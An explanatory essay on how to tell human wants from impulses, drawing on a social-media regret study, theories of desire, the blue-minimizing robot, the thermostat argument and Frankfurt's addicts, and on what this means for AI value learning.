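# Telling human wants from impulses, and what this means for building agents that share human values

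## The question and the terms it needs

In philosophy and psychology, a want, or desire, is a state of mind that directs a person towards some outcome. An impulse is a pull to act triggered by something in the person's surroundings. People usually explain one another's actions by wants (she is saving because she wants a house), but much of what they do looks more like a string of impulses, and it is often hard to tell which of the two caused a given act. This old problem in philosophy has become a practical one for artificial intelligence (AI) researchers who try to build systems that act on what people want, because they need a way to find out what that is.

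Someone picks up their phone to call a friend, sees a notification, and opens the app. An hour later they are still scrolling and have not called. What did they want during that hour?

Something close to this happens often. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2024) followed 17 Android users for a week. Participants gave their purpose before they entered a social media app, software captured the screen every five seconds, and each evening participants rated their regret about each session from 1 to 7. An AI model then sorted 34,313 screenshots by activity. Of 136 sessions that participants opened to communicate with someone, 90 also contained something else. One participant said of such a session, "I lost my purpose." The count of 90 probably overstates how often people drifted, because one stray screenshot was enough for a session to be counted, the catch-all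 category included home screens and blank screens, and the model matched the human coders on only about 80% of screenshots. Still, communication made up just 37% of the screenshots in sessions that people had opened for it.

### Four answers

Perhaps the person wanted to scroll, since the call was a tap away for the whole hour and they kept choosing the feed. Guo and colleagues report that this reasoning, which treats choosing to engage with an app as evidence of a preference for it, has made it hard to show that attention-grabbing designs harm anyone. The reasoning is appealing because it relies on what people do rather than what they like to say about themselves. It can also draw on psychology. *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) adopts a model of self-control in which the brain makes a single running estimate of reward, effort and forgone alternatives, rather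 than one in which two systems in the mind compete. A feed that offers quick reward for almost no effort tends to win. Under this model, the person did whatever scored highest at each moment.

Guo and colleagues nonetheless take regret as evidence that engagement can go against what people want. Ahmed and colleagues collected reports on 1,445 social media sessions from 21 people, most of them undergraduates, and found that regret rose with the gap between the time people had meant to spend and the time they spent. In separate regressions, the gap had a coefficient of 0.76 and session length had one of 0.36. When both were in the same model, the coefficient for the gap was 0.72 and the one for session length fell to 0.18. So people do not much regret a long session that they intended. These figures need caution, though, because the gap is itself self-reported, and someone who feels bad about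 an hour may well remember having meant to spend less.

The regret scores of Guo and colleagues also complicate the case for the call. Average regret was 2.87 when a session stayed on communication, 3.02 when it strayed, and 3.95 when participants had set out to browse. If regret is the test of what people wanted, straying did them little harm. Guo and colleagues suggest that people who send the message and then browse are content on the whole, but their comparison doesn't separate these people from those who never sent it, like the scroller in the example.

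Someone who answers "both" would say that the person wanted the call and the feed at once, with different parts of the mind. *Willpower, Human and Machine*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes instinctual drives with a planning part laid over them. A person can feel the desire to binge on crisps while exerting willpower against it. This fits how such hours feel, but it doesn't settle which part's wants belong to the person, and someone who wants to help the scroller needs to know that.

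The remaining answer is "neither". The essay *Humans aren't agents* compares people to a thermostat that turns on a furnace whenever its sensor reads below a set temperature. An observer might say that the thermostat wants the whole house warm. But if the upstairs vents are blocked, it does nothing to unblock them, and it now behaves as if it wanted only the downstairs warm. According to the essay, neither description captures what the thermostat really wants, because wanting is part of the observer's model, and each model works only in some surroundings. By the same reasoning, "wants to phone" predicts the person well when the screen is empty, "wants to scroll" predicts them well when a notification is showing, and there is no further fact about what they really want. *Social agency*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that people look so much as if they pursue goals because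 cultures spread the patterns of behaviour that happened to bring success, which gave people impulses that are already vaguely goal-directed. A participant in the discussion of *CFAR Takeaways*, a set of notes on teaching people to reason and plan, similarly describes humans as mostly "a kludge of impulses".

One reader of *Humans aren't agents* objected that nobody who modelled people as complicated thermostats would predict that one of them would write an essay about thermostats. Predicting behaviour that complex requires some idea of what people want. The essay's defender granted that people have wants in the everyday sense, in which talking about wants helps predict what people do, and denied only that a person's physical state determines one correct list of wants. That claim is narrower than the title suggests, but it is still a problem for anyone who hopes to extract the list.

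### Want, impulse, professed goal and endorsement

Four terms help keep these answers apart. A *want* is a state that directs a person towards some outcome, such as hearing the friend's voice. An *impulse* is a pull to act, set off by a present cue, that need not aim at any outcome beyond the act, as when the thumb goes to the red badge because the badge is there. A *professed goal* is something a person says or believes they are aiming at, whether or not it moves them ("I really must call more often"). *Endorsement* is a person's approval, on reflection, of being moved by a given pull. The scroller may feel a strong pull from the feed without endorsing it. Endorsement can vary with the occasion. One participant in the study by Guo and colleagues was less likely to regret using Facebook when it was a matter of "giving myself a nice break" than when it was a way to zone out or procrastinate.

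Philosophers dispute what a want is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes several families of theory. The most widely held starts from action, as does Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". In its simplest form, to want something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. Critics reply that a woman who stutters is disposed to act so as to stutter, but doesn't necessarily want to. Many philosophers therefore prefer a stricter version, in which to want something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one *believes* are likely to bring it about. The scroller's thumb habit is enough to count as a want under the simple version, but the stricter one also requires that the scroller be disposed to use other means of getting to the feed.

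Theories of desire differ on what the person wanted in this case. If wanting something means being disposed to take pleasure in its seeming to be so, the answer depends on whether the person enjoyed the hour. If it means believing the thing is good, or having it appear good, that favours saying the person wanted the call. T. M. Scanlon describes a sense of desire based on attention, in which a person wants something when their thoughts keep returning to considerations in its favour, as they might to the friend who is waiting. Timothy Schroeder identifies desires with the mechanisms of reward-based learning, which could support saying the person wanted the feed even if they see nothing good in it.

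The line between wants and impulses is not firm either. In *Pleasure and Desire*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that to desire something is to represent it with pleasure built in, and that every desire also includes an automatic urge to move, which leads to action unless the person holds it back. The pleasure enters into deliberation directly, while the urge enters only through the effort and unpleasantness of resisting it. If Carruthers is right, some impulses are components of wants, and asking whether a want or an impulse moved the thumb is partly asking which component of the want moved it.

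### Three questions

Arguments about the scroller often confuse three questions: what a want is, whether anyone can identify one, and whose verdict should count when the evidence conflicts. Settling one does not settle the others. Someone could be sure that wants are definite brain states and still doubt that a psychologist, a program or the person who has the wants can identify them. Even if a perfect instrument showed a strong want to scroll and a weak want to make a phone call, we would still not know whether a helpful phone should hide the feed.

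Whose verdict counts is partly an ethical question, and the phone data show why it is hard to avoid. Guo and colleagues had three kinds of evidence about each session: the purpose the participant gave at the start, screenshots of the activity, and the regret the participant reported that evening. For the sessions that strayed, the stated purpose suggests that the participant wanted the call, the screenshots suggest the feed, and the mild regret only weakly supports the call. Collecting more data of the same kinds would not settle which evidence to trust. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, similarly separates the problem of reading a system's values off its physical or computational state from the ethical problem of which values it would be best for a system to learn.

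### Terms from AI research

Petersen starts from the problem that human values are too complex for programmers to write down. The proposed solution is *value learning*, in which an AI system infers what people value from data about them. A phone assistant, for example, might infer from call logs and complaints about lost evenings that its owner cares about a friend. According to Petersen, the system should learn final values, which are things people value for their own sake, and not only instrumental ones, which are things they value as a means to something else. The chess program AlphaZero learned to protect its queen only because queens help to win games, and it will sacrifice one for a win. Calling the friend may likewise be only a means of keeping up the friendship, and a visit would do as well.

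A *policy* specifies what an agent does in each situation, for example "open the app if a badge is showing, and otherwise dial". A *reward function* assigns numerical scores to situations and actions, and researchers use it to represent what an agent wants. If a call that connects earns 30 points and each minute of feed earns 1, an hour of scrolling scores higher than the call. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives rewards and learns a policy that earns more of them. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward function from observed behaviour. Given a record of the lost hour, a program might infer that the feed scores higher than the call, although a mathematical result shows that behaviour alone cannot determine the scores. Inverse reinforcement learning builds on an older idea from economics, *revealed preference*, which is the preference an observer attributes to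 someone based on their choices. An economist with only the phone's log would record a preference for scrolling over phoning.

Papers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human wishes or values, often use such terms as if they meant the same thing. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, that many used "values" interchangeably with "preferences" and "intentions", and that 82% used preferences as a proxy for values. Goals are not clearly separated from values either, since much of this work rests on revealed preference theory, in which observers infer "values or goals" alike from behaviour. The percentages are approximate because the annotators agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined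 value. The sample also leans towards work on preferences, since Smart and colleagues drew it from papers that cite four well-known works on training AI with human feedback, which relies on preferences.

An earlier review of a different sample found similarly loose definitions. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) analysed 172 papers and judged their definitions of value alignment diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. They had screened for papers that attempted a definition, so definitions in the wider literature may well be worse.

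The choice of word changes what a system would learn. For the scroller, "preference" in the economist's sense refers to the feed, "intention" to the call, and "value" might refer to the friendship. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment (2024)* makes the related argument that preferences fail to capture the full meaning of human values, and that AI systems should be aligned with normative standards instead of anyone's preferences.

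### Three ways of building agents from people

The most direct way to build an agent from people is to have an AI system infer their values and then act on them. One method is inverse reinforcement learning. Another is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers typically ask people to compare pairs of a model's answers, fit a reward function to their choices, and then train the model to produce answers that score well. Both methods seem to require that people have wants for the system to find. If the lost hour contained no want, or two conflicting ones, the procedure will still produce scores, but they won't reveal the problem. *Humans aren't agents* concludes that such a system can at best learn a certain kind of story about human desires, and may have to learn from people how they tell it.

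An AI system can also imitate people without inferring anything about their values. Large language models begin this way, since their basic training objective, as Smart and colleagues explain, is to predict how an incomplete piece of text will continue. But a perfect copy of the scroller would also lose the hour to scrolling. In situations the training data did not cover, what the person would have done seems to depend on what they wanted, so a good copy would need to have learned their wants as well as their habits. Whether it has may be hard to tell from its words. In the discussion under *Humans aren't agents*, the essay's defender points out that a model could reproduce everything people say about wanting without having any component that functions as a want.

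The last approach is to train people, rather than machines, to be more goal-directed. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit organisation, taught workshops of this kind. *CFAR Takeaways* records a conversation with Andrew Critch, an early member of its team, who had assumed that people wanted things but did not know how to pursue them. Critch was surprised by how little they seemed to want things at all. In the discussion that follows, another instructor recalls teaching high-school students a technique that began with picking a goal. Nearly all of them picked something like starting their homework earlier, which the instructor took to be a phrase they felt some social loyalty to rather than an aim of their own. These are teachers' impressions, and nobody measured the students' wants. But the instructor's worry applies however common such students are. Training in how to pursue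 goals needs some want to strengthen, and without one it may only make people better at serving whatever goals are prevalent around them. Another participant thought that people often discover what they want by pursuing what they think they want and seeing how it turns out, in which case training could help even before people know what they want.

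## Wants as aims that persist when circumstances change

One way to tell a want from an impulse is to change a person's circumstances and watch what they do. A woman who wants to get to work normally drives there. If a flood closes the road she takes the train, and if the trains stop running she borrows a bicycle or rings a colleague for a lift. Her movements on these mornings have little in common except that they all end at the office. A man scratching a mosquito bite, by contrast, stops when the itch goes and doesn't look for other ways to scratch. On this account, a person who wants an outcome pursues it by whatever route is open, while an impulse lapses without its cue.

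The account appeals to anyone who has to judge what someone wants from outside, because it replaces a question about what is hidden in that person's mind with one that an experiment could answer. The person who scrolled for an hour instead of phoning a friend would count as wanting the feed only if they would have looked for it on a laptop when the app was down.

### The radio man and the robot

In 1993 the philosopher Warren Quinn described a case that poses a problem for this account. He imagined being in a "strange functional state" that makes him try to turn on any radio he sees turned off. He isn't trying to hear music, news or anything else, and the state consists only of this disposition. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, build a theory of desire around the case and add some details. The man acts on his beliefs and not by reflex, so he will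 enter a room because he believes there are radios in it, and stay out if he believes that someone has wired them to explosives. Nothing about turning on radios attracts him, and it serves no other purpose of his.

In Quinn's bare description of the man who turns on radios, the sight of a silent radio sets him off, which sounds like an impulse. But a man who goes into rooms because there are radios in them, and who would presumably plug in one that had come unplugged, is pursuing an outcome by several routes. On this account, he therefore wants the radios to be on, which is hard to accept. Quinn's own complaint was about reasons. The state may explain why the man turns on a radio, Quinn wrote, but "it does not make the act sensible".

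Quinn gave no argument for this verdict, so Smithies and Weiss supply one. They hold that someone has a reason to do something only if reflection alone would make it rational for them to believe they have one. (They mean reasons that bear on what is rational given what the person knows, not on what an all-knowing adviser would recommend.) When the radio man reflects, he finds no enjoyment and no benefit to anyone. He can't even find the disposition by reflection, and has to infer it from watching himself turn on radios. So he has no reason to turn them on, and since Smithies and Weiss think desires supply reasons, he has no desire to either. They think he lacks the relevant feelings, since a desire gives someone a reason only because it disposes them to feel attracted to a prospect or averse to going without it.

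This reflects the dispute between theories of desire that start from action and theories that start from seeing something as good. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, call the action-based view the main dogma on the subject, and the account of wants as persistent steering is a version of it. Defenders of the account can accept that the radio man has a want, though a pointless one, and treat what he has reason to do as a separate matter. That seems adequate for predicting him but less so for helping him, since it's hard to see what good buying him more radios would do. Requiring feeling is also problematic, because by the standard of Smithies and Weiss, a being without feelings could pursue something ingeniously for decades and never desire it.

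Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) describes a robot that seems to have the goal of destroying blue things until its circumstances change. It moves around with a camera and fires a laser wherever the amount of blue in the image passes a threshold. If a grey projector casts a blue hologram nearby, the robot shoots at the hologram every time and ignores the projector. If someone fits a lens that makes yellow look blue, it shoots yellow things and doesn't try to remove the lens. Alexander then adds a side module with human-level intelligence but no access to the program. After watching the laser, the module might conclude that it was on a quest to rid the world of blue, and once the lens was on, it might feel ashamed of its weak will. But its will plays no part in the shooting, because the program simply fires at whatever registers as blue. Only the programmers ever had a goal.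 Alexander suspects that people are often in the side module's position, as the radio man certainly is.

One participant in the discussion under *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* pointed out that the way the future depends on the robot's decisions has no influence on those decisions. A longer comment there turns this into a rough definition: an agent that takes action A is aiming at some fact about the world O to the extent that the way O depends on A explains A. In front of the hologram, shooting no longer gets rid of blue, yet the robot shoots as before, so getting rid of blue was not its aim. By contrast, when the flood changes which actions lead to the office, the woman's actions change. The definition also stops an act from counting as its own aim, because the fact that doing A leads to A's having happened is trivial and explains nothing. This fits the idea of an impulse as a pull that need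 not aim at anything beyond the act. The commenter later gave up on a draft meant to lay the groundwork for a full version, so the definition remains a sketch. It doesn't settle how much of an action the dependence must explain before the agent counts as wanting something.

### Three tests with buttons

Alexander then proposed tests that people can run on themselves in imagination. He imagines being on a diet and feeling tempted by a cookie in front of him. If the cookie were not there, but a red button would teleport one from the shop into his stomach, he reports that he would have no urge to press it. If a green button would remove the temptation, he would press it without hesitation, although he would then eat fewer cookies. If somebody took the cookie away and distracted him until he forgot about it, he would not be upset later at having missed it. A boy who hopes to be an astronaut responds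 differently to each test. He would press a button that made him an astronaut, and he would avoid one that removed the hope, because then he would never become one. If a distraction made him miss the chance to apply, he would be angry. Alexander concludes that the pull of the cookie is only an urge, since no part of his brain is trying to bring about a world in which he eats more cookies.

The three tests (delivery, removal and the missed chance) measure different things. Delivery checks whether the person still pursues the outcome once the cue and the usual route are gone. The missed chance checks whether the aim persists after the person has stopped thinking about it. Removal is close to the idea of direction of fit, which Lauria and Deonna describe. A belief should change when it doesn't match the world, but with a desire it is the world that should change, and it would be wrong to drop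 the desire merely because it is frustrated. Someone who happily presses the green button resolves the mismatch by giving up the desire instead of changing the world.

The button test depends on where the cookie arrives. If it arrives in the stomach, even a person who wanted to taste it would leave the red button alone, because the taste is the only part of eating a cookie that anyone looks forward to. If it arrived on the tongue, the dieter would be less certain to refuse, since people do drive across town at night for ice cream. Using anger at a missed chance as the test has a different weakness. One of Alexander's readers pointed out that a machine devoted to making paperclips would not get angry if a supernova destroyed some of its factories, and suggested that human anger is a signal to other people rather than a mark of having a goal. It would be safer to ask whether the person tries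 to make up the loss.

If a want is an aim that persists when circumstances change, then heroin addiction involves a want. A person in withdrawal may raise money, lie to relatives and look for a new dealer when the old one disappears, and few impulses steer anyone so flexibly. Another reader offered heroin as a clear case of an impulse, arguing that someone who wants peace on earth would refuse a button that removed the desire for it, while someone who "wants" heroin would press the equivalent button and consider the problem solved. Perhaps many addicts would, but a person in withdrawal would also press a button that delivered heroin, and someone furious about a missed dose that evening may be relieved about it a year later. Willingness to be rid of the desire shows only that the addict does not approve of being moved by it.

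The tests give odder results for thirst. A thirsty walker will head for a stream, a tap or a café, whichever is nearest. She would refuse a button that removed her thirst but left her dehydrated, though she would gladly press one that fixed both. By supper she won't mind having missed a glass of water at noon. The removal and missed-chance tests therefore class her thirst as an impulse, even though wanting a drink is plainly a want. Part of what a thirsty person wants is to stop being thirsty, and the removal button gives her that. When a want concerns the person's own sensations, removing the pull can satisfy it. A comment under *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* makes a similar contrast, saying that people would react very differently to a pill that turned them into masochists and one that turned them into murderers.

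With grief, the removal test goes wrong in the opposite direction, because people can hold on to a state of mind for reasons unrelated to where it steers them. A widow would press a button that brought her husband back, but she knows of no way to bring him back, so her actions may not reveal this, and an observer who looked only for steering could miss it. She might still refuse a button that ended her grief. The boy protects his hope because he won't reach space without it, but the widow cannot think that her grief makes her husband's return more likely. She may feel that grieving is part of still loving him, or that ending it with a button would be disloyal.

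A man in love wants the woman he loves to love him back, but he may well refuse to press a button that would make her do so, because he was not hoping for love produced by a button. A climber might turn down a helicopter ride to the summit for a similar reason. In both cases the route is part of the outcome, so "by whatever route is open" has to mean any route that leaves the outcome intact. This amendment is risky because, with enough conditions attached, any habit can pass as a want with a very specific object. The man with the mosquito bite, for example, could be said to want to scratch this itch, now, by hand. Asking whether someone would remove the desire if he could is no better as a test. If the woman turns the man in love down, he may long for a button that would end his love, even though it lasts through a new job, a new city and several years.

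### The thermostat argument

The button tests change a person's circumstances only a little. In *Humans aren't agents* (2019), Charlie Steiner asks what happens if the changes continue. His argument for comparing people with thermostats has four premises.

1. To say that something wants an outcome is to use a model of it, which predicts its behaviour over some range of circumstances.
2. Outside that range the model fails, as "wants the whole house warm" does for the thermostat with blocked vents.
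3. A better model can cover the wider range, but each such widening makes the description more concrete and less goal-like. In the end the thermostat "wants" to raise its output signal whenever the input voltage is below the voltage that the dial controls, and at that point the word adds nothing to the physics.
4. No range of circumstances is the correct one, so neither is any level of description.

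So no single fact settles what the thermostat really wants, and Steiner thinks the same of people. In the environment where humans evolved, he would have acted as if he wanted fresh fruit and vegetables. When Doritos are available, he eats those instead, so the description has to become "wants things that taste good". If heroin were pumped into his brain, he would act as if he wanted more, which an observer could predict by using anatomy and chemistry instead of his tastes. Steiner says the fruit-and-vegetables description failed because the environment had moved outside the range in which it worked, not because Doritos suit his true values better.

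A follow-up essay, Steiner's *The AI is the model*, extends the point from wants to their objects. If Steiner wants to go to the gym, nothing in a description of atoms corresponds to what he wants. To understand him, a machine needs an abstract model of him and equally abstract notions of "go" and "gym", which is why Steiner writes that "abstraction is contagious". A machine that fully understood people might convert all this into scores over entire histories of the world, but the result would be too big to build or use. The scores would have to cover histories because people care about duration and change. He therefore doubts that anyone can extract human values as a separate object and hand it to a planning system.

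The third premise holds for the thermostat but not for the woman on her way to work. A mechanical description of her, such as "leaves at eight and turns left", fails at the first closed road, while "wants to get to the office" stays accurate through a flood or a rail strike. For her, the more goal-like description works better as the range of circumstances widens, at least until it becomes very wide. Steiner can answer that this description would also fail if someone pumped heroin into her brain. It would, but her aim still persists through many more changes than the scratcher's itch does, and that difference is useful to know even though both have limits.

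The fourth premise is harder to reject. One might object that heroin gives a person a new want rather than exposing a flaw in the earlier description of them, so that there was one fact before the drug and another after it. This objection requires a way to separate circumstances that reveal a person's wants from circumstances that replace them. When Doritos arrived, people may have discovered that they had only ever wanted salt, fat and crunch, or they may have acquired a new want. The physical facts are the same either way. Steiner's argument still supports a weaker conclusion, that people can have robust wants without there being one correct list of them.

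### What the builder wants

A reader of *Humans aren't agents* replied that anyone who builds an AI system wants something from it, and that someone who wanted nothing would have no reason to build it or to refrain. In the reader's short dialogue making this point, A says that humans don't want things, and that it would be bad to build an AI that assumes they do. B asks what "bad" means. A says it means failing to lead to what the people concerned collectively want, but is stuck when B asks what "want" means.

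The essay's defender wrote a different ending, in which "bad" means contrary to what A ordinarily and contingently wants, according to A's current model of themself. B suggests that this model must be the privileged one, and that the AI could look for it. But A uses several models of themself, all vague and fallible. The defender compares the situation to train lines that run together for a while and then diverge. At the fork, neither asking which train the passengers had really wanted all along nor saying "whatever I do is what I wanted to do" helps them choose.

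By the end the two nearly agreed. The reader accepted that nobody can read a unique set of wants directly off a person's physical state, at least without much more psychology and philosophy, but doubted that all the vagueness mattered. If wants change over time, the reader argued, the AI can serve the present ones. If people use several models of themselves, their brains must weigh these somehow, and researchers could find out how. People already manage with fallible ideas of what they want. The reader did think it a serious problem that any model of wants works only within limits. This is probably the most important problem for AI, because a powerful system acting on such a model would change people's circumstances, and Steiner accepts that stories about human desires may then fail. The builder's reply shows that nobody can discuss what an AI *should* do without assuming that people want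 things, but it gives no reason to think those wants form a single list.

### Prediction and the intentional stance

Describing something in terms of wants also helps us predict behavior that would take a lot of work to predict from a mechanical description. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. We take the *physical stance* when we predict from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. We take the *design stance* when we assume it will work as designed, as most people do with their computers. We take the *intentional stance* when we treat it as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation, and expect it to act on them.

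Alexander illustrates the advantage with the computer game Civilization IV. He can't follow the program's code, but he can tell that an undefended city on the border is in danger, because conquering cities helps win the game. In the exchange over *Humans aren't agents*, the reader used the chess champion Garry Kasparov as an example. Anyone can predict that Kasparov will beat a randomly chosen opponent, but someone who tried to predict this by working out his moves would have to play as well as he does.

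Steiner's defender thought that a model which split the work of "wants" among several psychological parts might also predict people well. Dennett considered a more extreme case, in which Martians could predict every human movement from physics alone and had no use for beliefs and desires. He held that the patterns people call beliefs and desires would still exist in human behaviour, and that they predict it unusually well for something so simple. Such patterns are objective, though only someone who adopts the intentional stance can pick them out. Dennett allowed that when people are irrational enough, or conditions strange enough, there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs and desires they have. He and Steiner therefore agree that the list of a person's wants is not always determinate. But Steiner calls a thermostat's wants a convenient fiction. If Dennett is right, that is too strong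 for people, because a fiction would not keep predicting where Kasparov's games end up.

However, an observer could correctly predict the robot's behavior for years by treating it as a blue-minimizer, and then be wrong when the hologram appears. Knowing whether a pattern will continue in new conditions requires knowing something about the mechanism behind it. Good predictions of people in familiar surroundings support the claim that they have wants there, but don't show which of those wants would survive in surroundings nobody has yet seen.

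### People ask what they want

In a 2011 discussion under the LessWrong post *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Wei Dai proposed a robot that, unlike a thermostat, has an aim. It represents the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour, and scores outcomes by how few blue cells remain. Since the world is not a grid of coloured cells, Wei Dai asked what this robot would "actually want". The question is awkward for the account of wants as steering, because the robot plans towards an outcome that exists only in its model of the world.

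steven0461 replied that the robot certainly doesn't care, but that humans do because they have additional structure that the robot lacks. People can use that structure to answer the question, so we don't have to rely only on watching what they do on autopilot. steven0461 would offer some guesses about what they would want if their picture of the world turned out to be badly wrong, but would prefer to defer to a smarter version of themself. On this view, if someone decides they don't want to pursue a goal, the fact that their behaviour looks like pursuit of it gives them no reason to continue. Wei Dai summarized the idea by writing that "our 'actual values' come from our being philosophers, not our being consequentialists."

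The discussion raised two difficulties. One participant imagined a robot that gives the same thoughtful answer about deferring to a wiser self "and then goes right back to zapping blue". The part of the agent that answers must therefore have some control over what the agent does. The second difficulty is that philosophical intuitions differ between people much more than primitive desires do, so people may want very different things if their values come from philosophy. The participant who raised this added that their own philosophical values gave a lot of weight to their primitive ones.

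Years later a reader quoted the exchange against *Humans aren't agents*, arguing that the thermostat comparison leaves out the part of a person that "actually wants" something. The essay's defender mostly agreed, but observed that introspection is better at producing words than at producing a score for each state of the world. There is also no separate organ of introspection. Dividing a mind into a part that acts and a part that reflects is another abstraction, and people could draw the line in different places. Asking people what they want therefore does not remove the indeterminacy, but it does show that they can respond to it. Unlike a thermostat, a person who learns that their wants are unsettled can go on to settle them.

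### Discovering values or making them up

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on the theory of AI alignment, think that people find out what they want much as they learn facts. People say things like "I thought I wanted that, but it was a bit of a let-down", which sounds like correcting a mistaken belief. On this view, the evidence comes from feelings of reward such as enjoyment and disgust. In their example, someone tries escamoles for the first time and enjoys them. The eater is then told that escamoles are ant larvae, and disgust lowers their estimate of how much they value the dish. Learning that it is very healthy raises the estimate again without any feeling. Finally, the eater reflects that disgust at insects is built in and would have appeared whether or not they valued the dish, so they partly discount it. Statisticians call this *explaining away*. For example, a wet pavement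 suggests rain, but less strongly once you learn that the sprinkler was on.

On this view, an impulse is evidence of a want, and the person can discount that evidence on finding that the impulse has another cause. But Wentworth and Lorell claim only that people reason *as though* they had real values to learn about, and they leave open how far such values exist. Critics pressed them on this point. One objected that if I expect to love something and it disappoints me, I have learned about the thing and not about my values. A teenager who grows out of a conviction may also have changed values rather than corrected an error.

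A harder objection is that nothing settles which feelings to discount. Wentworth and Lorell's side compared values to a computer-generated apple on a television. No real apple exists, yet viewers can learn about the one on the screen, and if half the screen turns blue, they will blame the television. The critic answered that without a real apple, no fact determines whether the television failed or the apple turned half blue. People do disagree like this about their own feelings. Some are horrified by the idea of a machine that would give them perfect experiences in place of real life, while others can't see what they would lose. Wentworth and Lorell's side replied that science often uses quantities that the data don't completely determine. Even someone who knew the speed of every particle in a gas would be slightly unsure of its temperature, as the standard statistical model defines it. This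 comparison is of limited help, because almost any reasonable starting assumption about the gas leads to nearly the same temperature. Two people with much the same feelings could disagree about the experience machine because they started from different assumptions, and further evidence might never bring them to agree.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?* considers the possibility that people first invent their goals and then come to have them. A newborn has reflexes, hunger, a tendency to look at faces and other built-in causes of behaviour, but few values. Later, on this hypothesis, people look back at what they have done, ask what a coherent agent would have been trying to achieve by it, and adopt the answer as a goal. They then pursue that goal further than the original causes would have taken them, interpret their new behaviour in the same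 way, and repeat the cycle. Benson-Tilsen describes this as a sort of inverse reinforcement learning that people perform on themselves. On the same hypothesis, children can also adopt goals that they read into their parents' behaviour.

Some findings in psychology fit the hypothesis. People who have agreed to display a small sign are much more likely to agree later to a big, ugly one with a similar message, perhaps because they take their first step as a sign that the cause matters to them. But sometimes a good deed makes people feel licensed to do the opposite next time. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that the hypothesis can easily be made to fit different outcomes. Infants take a special interest in snakes without clearly fearing them, while perhaps 40% of adults say they are afraid of them. Those adults might have noticed their interest and concluded that snakes are dangerous, but they might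 as well have concluded that snakes are good to eat. Infants also stare at faces, which few people grow up to fear. The hypothesis still needs a rule for choosing among the many goals that would make sense of the same past. It does predict that someone who has adopted a goal should keep acting on it when nobody is watching, which distinguishes it from the rival idea that people only profess values to impress others.

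If the hypothesis is even partly right, a mistaken description of a person can become true. The robot's side module was wrong to think that it had been on a quest against blue, but if given control of the laser, it could take up the quest and would then shoot the projector. Similarly, an AI system that tells its user what they seem to want could help create that want. Benson-Tilsen asks how a fictitious goal differs from one that is real but tacit, or that the person pursues badly. The account of wants as steering suggests checking this by blocking the usual route before the person has put any goal into words. If they look for another route, the goal was already guiding them. If they start looking only after describing themselves as having the goal, the description probably came first.

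## Urges people reject and goals they profess but do not pursue

If wants are persistent aims, someone addicted to heroin wants heroin, and their wish to be rid of the craving is just a weaker aim that they keep failing to act on. Many philosophers think this leaves out the addict's own rejection of the craving. They prefer a second account, in which a person wants whatever they endorse being moved by. On this account, the unhappy addict wants to stay clean, whatever they do. Likewise, the person who scrolled for an hour wanted to phone the friend, if that was the desire they endorsed on reflection.

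### Three addicts

Most versions of this account descend from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt was trying to explain free will and did not offer a theory of wants as such. Sider defines the terms in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A person's *will* is the desire that leads them to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire, and a *second-order volition* is a wish for a particular desire to be one's will. Frankfurt gave the example of a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving in order to understand them. The doctor would be horrified if the craving led to an injection, and so has a second-order desire but no second-order volition.

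Frankfurt then described three people with the same addiction. The unwilling addict has a desire to take the drug and a desire to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win. When the craving wins anyway, he can say with some justification that a force other than himself moved him. The wanton may have both desires too, but he has no preference about which one wins. *Frankfurt's Theory*, a set of course notes, quotes Frankfurt as saying that the wanton "does not care about his will". The willing addict is glad of his craving and would do what he could to renew it if it began to fade.

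Frankfurt holds that people have free will when they are free to will what they want to will, much as they act freely when they do what they want to do. The unwilling addict lacks this freedom, and so does the willing addict, because the craving would have moved him even if he had objected to it. Frankfurt still held the willing addict responsible for taking the drug, because he also took it on his own account. This fits Frankfurt's argument elsewhere that responsibility does not require alternatives. As the philosopher Greenspan explains, his examples involve people who act for "reasons of [their] own" although other causes, unknown to them, would have produced the same act.

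A wanton need not be impulsive in the ordinary sense. Frankfurt allowed that wantons can reason about how to get what they want, so a wanton addict could spend weeks planning a burglary. Someone can therefore steer towards an outcome without endorsing the pull towards it. Frankfurt also counted animals and small children as wantons, so the second account, taken literally, implies that a dog straining towards a bone wants nothing, which is hard to believe. It is more plausible as an account of which of a person's several wants represent that person. A phone assistant faces that question when its owner's pulls conflict.

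### Where approval gets its authority

The unwilling addict's desire to abstain counts as what he really wants because a second-order volition supports it. But that volition is itself a desire, and he may doubt it, perhaps because he suspects that he wants to be sober only out of fear of his parents. If the volition needs support from a third-order volition, that one will need a fourth, and so on. If it needs no support, it is unclear why the first-order desire did. Gary Watson raised this objection in 1975, arguing that higher-order desires only add to the number of competing desires.

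Frankfurt had answered in 1971 that people can end the series by committing decisively to one of their desires. He later compared this to checking a sum. Someone who has added a column twice and got the same total can reasonably stop, because they expect further checks to agree. Later still, he said that people need only be satisfied with a desire, meaning they have no interest in changing it. This stops the regress, but people also lose interest in changing when they are worn out or have given up, and resignation seems a poor guide to what someone wants.

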